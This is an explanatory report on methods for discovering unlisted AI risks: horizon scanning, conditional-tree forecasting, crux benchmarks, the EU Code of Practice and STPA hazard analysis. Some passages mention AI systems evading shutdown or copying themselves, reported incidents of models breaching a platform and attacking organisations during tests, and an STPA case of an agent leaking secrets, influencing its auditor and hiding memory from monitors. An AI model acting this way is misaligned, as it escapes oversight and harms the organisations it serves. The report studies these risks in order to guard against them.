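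The conservation scan's organisers now combine the scores using medians instead of means, which Sutherland and Ockendon describe as a way to reduce bias. A median stops one or two people from pushing an issue up the list with extreme scores, but it can also cancel out the views of a well-informed minority, as in this invented vote by 26 people.

| Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Issue A: 950 from ten people, 300 from 16 | 550 | 300 |
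| Issue B: 500 from everyone | 500 | 500 |
| Issue C: 1,000 from one person, 300 from 25 | 327 | 300 |

Issue A has a higher mean than B but a lower median. The real scan takes medians of ranks, but the effect is much the same. The bioengineering scans averaged the scores after adjusting for how generously each person scored and how widely their scores varied, so an enthusiastic minority had more influence. Issue C, which has only one supporter, does badly under either rule.

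Disagreement of this kind is normal. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in the first round of the 2017 scan with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone ranks the issues in the same order), and got 0.15. They call this agreement substantial, and it is too strong to be due to chance, but it is near the bottom of the scale. The typical correlation between two people's rankings was 0.11.

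Averaging many people's scores makes the result more stable than this suggests. The published figures imply that 21 people's scores went into the analysis. A standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

(21 × 0.11) / (1 + 20 × 0.11) = 0.72

This is roughly the expected correlation between the average rankings of two such panels drawn from the same pool of people. Their shortlists would overlap a good deal, but whether some issues near the cut-off were included would depend on who was on the panel.

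Organisers have tried several ways to protect unusual ideas. In 2017 participants could save an issue that was about to be eliminated, and they saved two. In 2020 Kemp and colleagues secretly appointed four "devil's advocates", two to propose more speculative issues and two to argue against the dominant view at the workshop. Keeping the roles secret might avoid the weakness that Nemeth found in dissent that the group knows is acted.

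The devil's advocates proposed nine issues. Six reached the shortlist and four (44%) reached the final 20, compared with 24% of the long list. Kemp and colleagues call this disproportionate success, but the numbers are small. Nine issues picked at random from the long list would do at least as well roughly 15% of the time. The devil's advocates' issues were also not much more novel than the rest. On average, 68% of participants had heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues. The gap widens to nine points only if one leaves out the two best-known of these nine issues.

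The 2020 rankings changed considerably after discussion. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues infer that deliberation shifted people's views. It probably did, although 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, so some of the change may reflect who attended. The first vote was a poor guide to what people would think once they understood the issues, so some of the 40 or so issues that the panel never discussed might have risen just as far.

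Keeping the discarded ideas is a simple precaution. Kemp and colleagues published their participants' anonymous score sheets, and a similar exercise on Antarctic science published all of the roughly 1,000 questions submitted, as well as the 80 selected. An AI company could keep such records internally and review the low-scoring ideas whenever a new kind of incident occurs. It could probably also afford to scan more than once a year. The conservation scan's annual budget was £9,000 in 2019, though that can't have covered much of its participants' time.

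### What automation adds

In 2018 a British public-health team described spending half of each day searching nearly a hundred internet sources by hand for rumours of undiagnosed diseases and unusual deaths. The UK Health Security Agency has since experimented with language models that read news reports, remove duplicates, and summarise the disease or symptom, place and date in each report. The reports come from a database of news in more than 100 languages. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and other possible uses.

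Finding signals in text is a separate task from judging which of them matter. Suppose a program scans 10,000 reports a day, five of which are early signs of a real threat. If it catches 90% of the real signs and wrongly flags 1% of the other reports, it will flag about 104 reports a day, of which only four or five will be real. This cuts the reading by about 99%, but someone still has to decide which of the flagged reports to act on.

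The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, an older Australian system, shows how the two tasks fit together. It collects news, research and social media posts that contain words such as "outbreak" or "dead". Software helps to filter them, and registered users promote the important ones. The system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an affected farm in France. Further work showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. The Australian government then required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival. The original report became useful because someone asked how the virus had travelled. The answer, second-hand equipment, changed the government's decision and would not have appeared on a list of oyster diseases.

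In their 2020 chapter, Wintle and colleagues list three limits on automated scanning. The information has to be online already, it may be private or behind a paywall, and a keyword search requires some idea of what to look for. Language models ease the third limit because they can recognise a description of an illness without being given its name. They don't ease the first two, so a search will still miss an engineer's unwritten worry about a supplier's software.

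Miles and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Copilot chatbot on questions that involve judgement. They asked whether reports of bird flu causing conjunctivitis in cattle were a weak signal (an ambiguous early sign) of a threat to human health. Copilot did not answer directly, but treated the reports as a signal and suggested risks and precautions. It did better when asked about a rise in internet searches for conjunctivitis, beginning with other possible explanations. These trials date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the results are weak evidence about what such a tool could do now.

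In another trial, Copilot predicted that a substantial minority of an expert panel would choose bacteria as the likely cause of a future pandemic, while nearly all the members of a real Brazilian panel chose a virus. Miles and colleagues suggest using such differences to start a discussion and counter groupthink. That seems sensible, as long as nobody treats the simulated votes as evidence about pandemics. The prediction reflects past writing, which may include a point the real panel overlooked or may be out of date.

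They conclude that people should continue to judge which signals matter, partly because chatbots make mistakes. That reason weakens as models improve. A more lasting reason is that nobody can tell whether a weak signal was real until the trend has either appeared or failed to appear, but this makes an expert's judgement just as hard to check.

A recent European project divided the work in the same way. *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) used AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources to identify more than 8,000 research gaps, which a panel of experts reduced to 127 questions. Few panels would have had time to extract that many gaps by hand. But the project was setting research priorities, not searching for unknown risks, and the analysis started from material already in the 87 sources.

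Language models can also propose issues themselves. While preparing for the 2026 conservation workshop, the organisers found that submitters had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. Neither reached the final 15, but this is very little evidence about whether a language model can supply a good issue. The panel gave both issues extra scrutiny, and if both were on the shortlist of 35, a random selection would have excluded them both about a third of the time.

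## Interviewing experts to find better forecasting questions

Panels in a horizon scan vote to choose between issues. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more quantitative method. They asked experts what could happen in the next few years that would change their minds about a distant danger, turned the answers into forecasting questions, and calculated how useful each question was. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes the project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

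The "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. A conditional tree is a diagram that leads to this question through earlier events, each of which would make extinction more or less likely.

### From an interview to a forecasting question

The project had the following steps:

1. Researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts, most of them in AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee began by estimating the probability of extinction.
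2. The interviewee brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's own judgement.
3. The interviewee chose the best event and gave a new estimate of extinction supposing that it happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070.
4. A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions.
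5. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick forecasts, along with other criteria, to pick questions for closer study, and eventually studied 13.
6. The same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, and on each of ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. Eleven experts rated three or six questions each.

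An interviewee whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions could win $1,000. The 24 interviewees were in effect a large nominal group, with an interviewer prompting each member.

One resulting question is about an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

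### The value of information

The value of information (VOI) is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change the estimate for another. Let P(U) be a forecaster's probability for the ultimate question and P(c) the probability that the earlier event happens. If it happens, the forecaster moves to P(U|c), and if it doesn't, to P(U|not c). A consistent forecaster's two new estimates must average out to the old one:

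P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of each move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a move from an old probability to a new one, it is

D = new × log₂(new/old) + (1 − new) × log₂((1 − new)/(1 − old))

VOI is the average of the two moves, weighted by how likely each is:

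VOI = P(c) × D(if c happens) + P(not c) × D(if it doesn't)

The most a forecaster could learn is the answer to the ultimate question, which is worth −P(U) log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log₂ (1 − P(U)). Dividing VOI by this figure gives the percentage of maximum VOI. This matters because a forecaster who starts at 0.1% has far less uncertainty to remove than one who starts at 17%.

On average, the experts gave extinction about a 17% chance and the disempowerment event a 37% chance, and they thought the event would multiply the risk of extinction by 1.9. For a single person with those views, P(U|c) is 0.17 × 1.9, or about 32%, and P(U|not c) is (0.17 − 0.37 × 0.323) / 0.63, or about 8%.

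| | Chance | New estimate | Size of move (bits) | Chance × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 37% | 32% | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| Event doesn't happen | 63% | 8% | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| VOI | | | | 0.068 |

The maximum for someone who starts at 17% is 0.658 bits, so this person's score is about 10% of the maximum. But the experts' mean score for the question was 1.26%. McCaslin and colleagues warn that group averages don't reproduce the mean scores, because they calculated a score for each person and then averaged the scores.

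Two hypothetical experts show how large the difference can be. Both start with an estimate of 17%. One gives the event a 70% chance but wouldn't change their estimate if it happened, so they score zero. The other gives the event only a 4% chance but would multiply their estimate by 2.8 if it happened, so they score 2.3%. On average, they give the event a 37% chance and would multiply their estimate by 1.9, the same as in the table, but their average score is about 1.2%.

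### Nine times as informative

The table shows some of the mean scores, as percentages of maximum VOI.

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment (by 2030) | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible (by 2030) | Interview | 1.37% | 0.18% |
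| No aligned general AI exists (by 2070) | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces it has solved superintelligence alignment (by mid-2027) | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
| Machines match human intelligence (by 2040) | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI systems buy goods and services autonomously (by 2030) | Interview | 0.02% | 0.98% |

According to the superforecasters, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same period (p = .025). Those for 2050 to 2070 were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question.

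A few strong opinions had a large effect on these averages. One superforecaster gave the disempowerment event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Even without it, going by the published averages, the interview questions for 2030 would still be roughly six times as informative as the platform ones.

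The researchers' selection method is a bigger problem. They chose most of the interview questions at least partly for their high ratings in an earlier round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, they also included two randomly picked interview questions that had rated poorly in that round. The superforecasters gave these 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the platform questions. The advantage may therefore come from having 75 questions to choose from, many of them quite ordinary.

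The ratings were also unstable. Across the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The superforecaster who gave the disempowerment question 25% had given it 1.8% in the one-minute round, with the same wording. The two rounds agreed much more closely on the later questions.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that forecasting sites don't aim to maximise VOI, so it isn't surprising that a deliberate search did better. But the researchers didn't compare their method with a deliberate search that took less work, such as asking another 24 experts to spend an hour alone writing down events that would change their minds.

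The two groups also found different questions valuable. Of the 13 questions that both groups rated, the pathogen question came fourth for superforecasters and twelfth for experts, while the aligned AI question came seventh for superforecasters and first for experts. A question's VOI score therefore depends on the group as well as the question, so a safety team that wants to persuade a sceptical board might need different questions from the ones it finds most useful itself.

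### Were these ideas missing?

McCaslin and colleagues also checked whether the interview questions were new by comparing them with 265 AI questions on forecasting platforms. Alignment made up 20% of topics in the interview set and 12% on the platforms, while harms caused by AI made up 20% in the interview set and 7% on the platforms. The platforms had a larger share of questions about AI capabilities and investment.

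One researcher then checked whether the platforms already covered the experts' 31 ideas about alignment.

| How much of the idea a platform question covered | Ideas |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1 |
| Most of it | 1 |
| Part of it | 12 |
| Little of it | 12 |
| None of it | 5 |

The platforms completely covered one idea, a major AI accident, which closely matches the Metaculus question on AI malfunctions described earlier. One idea they didn't cover at all was that the next generation of machine-learning researchers might have a culture that takes alignment seriously.

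These ratings are the judgement of one person, who had carried out 11 of the 24 interviews and helped to write the questions. Ratings by someone who didn't know where each question came from would have been more convincing. The comparison also measures only what forecasting sites had missed, so a question could be new to forecasters even if the expert had worried about the problem for ten years. Many interviewees said that the exercise made them think in new ways and produce ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had, but the researchers didn't count those ideas.

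### What the method filters out

VOI measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. If everyone is wrong about how an event is connected to extinction, a useless question can get a high score. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again after the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they changed their estimates as they had predicted. That would test whether people know what would change their minds, but it wouldn't show whether they were right about extinction.

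Working through the questions may also have changed the estimates. Seven superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of outcomes for four high-scoring questions. Two of them had by then roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers say the increases could be due to events in the intervening months or to thinking through scenarios. The second explanation would fit Tetlock's finding that detailed scenarios raise the probabilities experts give.

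The rule that an event must be at least 10% likely is the most serious restriction for anyone looking for surprises. It would have excluded the runaway loop of orders at the invented company, which had a probability of 8%. The rule is useful because interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and forecasters usually learn little from a question that will almost certainly resolve No. But VOI already takes probability into account, and the superforecaster's 25% score came from an event they thought only 0.5% likely. The researchers could have dropped the rule and used the scores to reject events too unlikely to matter.

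The need for resolution criteria also changes ideas. One expert's warning sign was the arrival of AI that is advanced, makes plans and understands its strategic situation, as defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The question writers turned this into whether Carlsmith would say by 2030, with at least 90% confidence, that such an AI exists. Forecasters can settle that question only if Carlsmith, or a panel standing in for him, recognises the AI when it arrives, and the question is now partly about his opinions.

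The method is also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished questions, and suggest that language models or paid volunteers could do some of the work.

### Paying for good questions

The idea of conditional trees came from the 2022 proposal by Karger and colleagues to make question-writing a competitive task. They wanted teams to practise on games such as Battleship, where researchers can compare each guess with the mathematically best one, and then build trees for real risks. A panel of superforecasters would judge a possible event A by its Evidence Ratio:

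Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / (ε + average spread)

Here X is the disaster, the spread is the standard deviation of the panel's estimates, averaged over the two cases, and ε is a small constant. Suppose the panel's average estimate of the chance of disaster is 20% if A happens and 5% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 points. The ratio is about 15/5, or 3.

The Evidence Ratio is higher when experts agree, which could count against unusual ideas. Suppose half the panel thinks a runaway loop between two AI systems would raise the risk of disaster to 40%, while the other half sees no connection and stays at 5%. Everyone puts the risk at 5% if no loop occurs. The gap between the averages is now 17.5 points, larger than before, but the spreads are 17.5 and zero, so the ratio falls to 2. The average VOI score used in *Conditional Trees* is more favorable to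 such an idea because a few people who find it important can raise the mean, but so can one careless answer.

The proposal also deals with the long wait for distant events to resolve. In Reciprocal Scoring, two teams of accurate forecasters each try to predict the other team's median judgement, including its judgement of which questions are worth asking. The teams get their scores within days. Karger and colleagues argue that with the right ground rules, each team's best strategy is to think hard and report its honest view, but they acknowledge that teams may agree because they share a misconception. A team also has a reason to leave out a consideration if it expects the other team to overlook it.

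### Cruxes between people who disagree

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which it worked with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find cruxes. At the start, the median participant in the concerned group gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

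The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views the most. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one of the best was expected to close about 5% of the gap (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points). The strong cruxes included whether METR or a similar AI testing group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Popular topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes.

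This modest result may be unsurprising, even though sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and concerned participants a median of 31. As the institute points out, if a single question could be expected to settle much of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The result is also limited to the questions that these participants thought of, and the institute invited readers to propose better ones.

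It also suggested looking for "red and green flags", very unlikely events that would greatly change one side's view. A list of flags would be useful alongside a conditional tree because it could include the unlikely events that the 10% rule excludes. A company could put the runaway loop on its list and decide in advance what to do if it saw such a loop.

### Long lists and automatic questions

Another approach is to write down many questions and decide later which ones forecasters can answer. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, gives each question one to three stars for importance. It marks which three-star questions suit a forecasting tournament, which need a rough calculation, and which call for a research project or new data. It also marks some that may be impossible to resolve, such as how likely the first AI model trained with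 ten times GPT-4's computing power would be to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet.

Keeping such questions is an advantage, because a danger is no less important when nobody can write resolution criteria for it. The list also includes a proposal for a "resolution council", a group that would settle vague questions by judgement. Such a council might have preserved more of the meaning of the expert's warning sign about AI that makes plans.

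The star ratings are the list's weak point because they are the compilers' opinions and aren't backed by a test like VOI. For example, the list gave only one star to the question of when an AI would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI's progress in mathematics later helped change de Neufville's mind about language models.

Computers can now write forecasting questions much faster than people. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with revenue forecasts for large companies. The agents searched the web and wrote 14,073 questions. Other agents then checked whether each question was clear, worthwhile and possible to resolve, and 1,499 remained after filtering and deduplication. Bosse and colleagues estimate that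 about 4% of the finished questions have to be cancelled because of a flaw or missing data, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

The system was built to test AI forecasters, so its questions were meant to be varied, difficult and quick to resolve. All were due to resolve within about three months of being written. Of the 12 topic groups, the largest were regulation, American government policy and financial markets, and none was about AI risk. But the system does make it much faster to turn a rough idea into a question with precise criteria, which is a slow step in *Conditional Trees*. An AI company could give the system notes from a premortem instead of a news article.

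The supply of ideas is still limited. Bosse and colleagues found that without a text to start from, language models tended to repeat themselves or suggest topics that were too broad. Starting from the news solves this, but it favours subjects that reporters already cover. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that questions about events already in the news lean towards things that happened, and can be so specific that a forecaster who knows where they came from can guess the answer. Bosse and colleagues avoided this by asking about future events, and roughly 29% of their questions resolved Yes.

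### Can language models find cruxes?

Two papers from autumn 2026 test whether language models can also do the experts' part of the job. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where prices act as probabilities. Each model received the same recent news articles and had to name an event that would resolve within a 30-day window. *CruxBench* then compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after the crux resolved, measuring the size of the move in the same way as *Conditional Trees*. A market shows the price move only for the outcome that happened, so this can't give the VOI of a single crux, but the average over many cruxes estimates a model's VOI.

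| Crux chosen by | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested | 0.016 |
| Random choice of moment | 0.007 |
| Hindsight, picking the largest price move | 0.129 |

Only three of the eight models did significantly better than a random moment. No model could come close to the hindsight score, because many price moves are noise or surprises that nobody could have named beforehand. More capable models scored higher (a correlation of 0.90), and AI companies have released stronger models since, so today's best would probably do better.

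When Dai and colleagues told other AI forecasters how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had resolved, the forecasters' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Small differences in wording had a large effect on a crux's score. For a question about whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, one model asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved after the arrests but hardly moved after the charges four days later, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002.

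Market prices are a more objective standard than eight people's opinions, but they are a poor test for considerations that everyone has missed. If no trader sees that an important event bears on the ultimate question, the price won't move when the event happens, so a model that found the connection would get no credit.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can anticipate what their forecasts will depend on in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*. They had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each. They defined a crux as a factual question that two of the forecasts answered differently and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They also gave the model all the scouting reports that the forecasts would use and asked it to name the cruxes in advance.

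The researchers mixed the two sets of cruxes together and grouped those with the same meaning. Only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both sets, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels showing which set each crux came from. So the model's predictions matched its real disagreements less often than they would by chance. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. The gap also appeared with three other model families and on 15 Metaculus questions. However, the models making the predictions were small, and the comparison counted trivial and important cruxes equally.

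*Conditional Trees* relies on people saying in advance what would change their minds, which these models did badly. Humans may be better at it, but the experiment suggests a way to check. Researchers could ask experts to name their cruxes, then have each expert write a full forecast with reasons, and compare the forecasts to find where they differ. This would find considerations that some experts used and others overlooked, but not those that none of them had thought of.

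## The European duty to look for unlisted AI risks

Companies can usually choose whether to run a premortem, a horizon scan or a round of expert interviews. In the European Union, however, companies that build the most advanced AI models have a legal duty to assess the models' risks. The official code of practice for meeting this duty requires them to look for risks beyond the ones it names.

The duty applies to models that could pose a systemic risk. The EU's AI Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and significantly affects the European market. The effect can come from the number of people the models reach, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models.

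### Four named risks and an open list

The search for other risks is part of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Every signatory with such a model has to assess four named risks:

- The model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
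- The model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model could enable someone to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers.

To find any others, the company takes the following steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that might be systemic, starting from the five areas of harm in the legal definition. The Code gives examples to draw on, including major accidents, damage to mental health, harm to animals and concentration of power.
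2. It analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. The Code lists 37 possible sources and treats that list as incomplete.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It writes scenarios in which each systemic risk leads to harm.

In the first step, the company must consider what it knows about this model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from independent experts and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It then estimates how likely and severe each risk is, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company must repeat this process until all the identified risks are acceptable.

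An unidentified risk can't fail that test. The company must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and it could use the margin to allow for the catch-all. But the Code gives different examples of what the margin should cover, including capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that people get around.

The list of sources could help an engineer think of the runaway loop of orders at the invented company. It includes conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems, which is a good reason to ask about the supplier's system. The third step would probably then exclude the loop from consideration, because one company's surplus orders don't have a significant impact on the European market. Surplus orders might have that impact if thousands of companies used the same model to buy their supplies. The Code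 also places the duty on the model's developer, which may know little about how a particular customer has connected the model to a supplier. Developers have to consider the software around a model only as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

### How hard a company has to look

Samwald and colleagues suggest eight ways to gather information that isn't tied to one model:

- web searches
- literature reviews
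- analyses of competing models
- reviews of training data
- reviews of past incidents
- forecasts of general trends
- interviews or panels with experts
- surveys and consultations with the public

These are examples, so a company can choose among them. Consulting the public may be the most useful way to find affected groups that specialists overlook, such as the hospital whose records were on the servers in the power-grid case.

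Signatories must include open-ended testing in their evaluations "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this requirement is in the part of the Code about analysing risks the company has already identified, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of the risk in question. For example, people testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks have to look for surprises about cyberattacks. If they notice a completely different type of danger, the company adds it to the list of risks only when it goes back to the first step.

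This makes the duty narrower than it first appears. But signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the Code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company that noticed an unexpected danger and ignored it because it belonged under another heading would have a weak defence.

The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable are also more flexible for unlisted risks. For the four named risks, the company has to define measurable levels, based at least partly on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This is reasonable, since it is hard to set a threshold for a danger that nobody has learned to measure, but it gives the company more discretion over the risks that outsiders know least about.

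The Code doesn't set a minimum number of additional risks, so a company can follow every step, find nothing beyond the first four, and still comply. The company must describe how it searched in a report to the AI Office before releasing the model, so the regulator can at least see whether the search was a two-day workshop or a year of interviews.

The company must keep looking for risks after release. It has to monitor how people use the model, and the suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who report faults. It must also usually give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where available. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

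This access may uncover more unlisted risks than the internal process, because outsiders are less likely to share the developer's assumptions. But its value depends on who receives it, and the company sets the selection criteria. A panel of only cybersecurity specialists would probably find mostly cybersecurity problems.

### Who signed, and what happened next

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way, and companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with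 the most advanced models, so some of the 21 signatories may not be searching for unlisted risks.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before these powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

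The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include risk assessment. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the EU.

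By then, the regulator had two specific incidents to ask about. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was high time for AI companies to get their house in order. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

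The Commission asked both companies for information in October. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

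The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers had already questioned the Act's scope when the inquiry became public in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the exemption applies, companies might have no duty under the Act to anticipate harm from their own tests.

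Even where the law clearly applies, the regulator relies heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission has not yet publicly decided whether any company's search for unlisted risks was good enough, so companies have little guidance on how thorough a search must be.

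### Hazard analysis, step by step

One way to search thoroughly is to use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers developed for other dangerous systems and use in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. Some older methods examine one component at a time to find how each could break. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as intended, as in the runaway loop.

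The invented company could apply it to its ordering system as follows:

1. **Losses.** The team lists the outcomes that it wants to prevent. One is that the company runs out of money.
2. **Hazards.** The team lists the conditions that could lead to a loss in bad circumstances, such as "the system orders far more than the company needs". Reversing each hazard gives a safety rule, in this case that the system must not order far more than the company needs.
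3. **Control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who or what controls what. A manager sets a budget for the ordering system, which sends orders to the supplier's system. Stock levels, prices and delivery dates come back as feedback.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For every instruction in the diagram, the team asks four questions about how it could lead to a hazard.
5. **Loss scenarios.** The team works out why each unsafe action might happen.

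The table shows the fourth step for one instruction, "place an order".

| Question | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| What if the system doesn't do it? | A part runs out and production stops |
| What if it does it when it shouldn't? | The system orders parts that nobody needs |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | The system reorders before it has counted the last delivery |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The system keeps ordering after the warehouse is full |

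In the fifth step, the team has to explain why the company's system would keep ordering. The diagram shows that it uses the supplier's delivery dates. The supplier's system might respond to a large order by quoting later dates, and the company's system might then order more in case of a shortage. Both systems would be working as their designers intended, but together they would create the loop. The team could then add a cap on automatic orders.

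The method works partly because it breaks the question "what could go wrong?" into smaller ones. The four questions may help in the same way as the category names in Bond and colleagues' experiments, but they don't guarantee that a team will find the risks. If the team's diagram had ended at the company's own systems, the team would have treated the delivery dates as external inputs and had no reason to ask what determined them.

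### STPA applied to an AI research agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can read secret code and use the internet, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and Mylius wanted to see what STPA would add.

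Mylius began the analysis with six possible losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard that could cause it, the agent sending secret data to outsiders. Mylius mapped 14 people, teams, programs and other entities, including a human auditor, several automatic monitors and the internet. The instructions between them are numbered up to at least 24, so asking four questions about each would give at least 96 possibilities to consider. Mylius worked through four of the resulting unsafe actions in detail, chosen to show a range of causes.

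| Unsafe action | Why it might happen |
|---|---|
| The safety team shuts the agent down too late | Managers want urgent research finished, and the team has no authority to overrule them |
| A memory reset leaves information behind | The software has a fault, and nothing checks that the reset worked |
| The auditor approves harmful work | The designers assumed that the agent couldn't influence the auditor |
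| The agent keeps information between tasks | Nobody is monitoring for this use of the company's file storage |

The first is a cause that engineers might easily leave out of a technical analysis. The shutdown procedure works, but it doesn't protect the company because the people who should use it are under pressure not to. A premortem might well find this cause too, especially if the safety team had experienced such pressure before.

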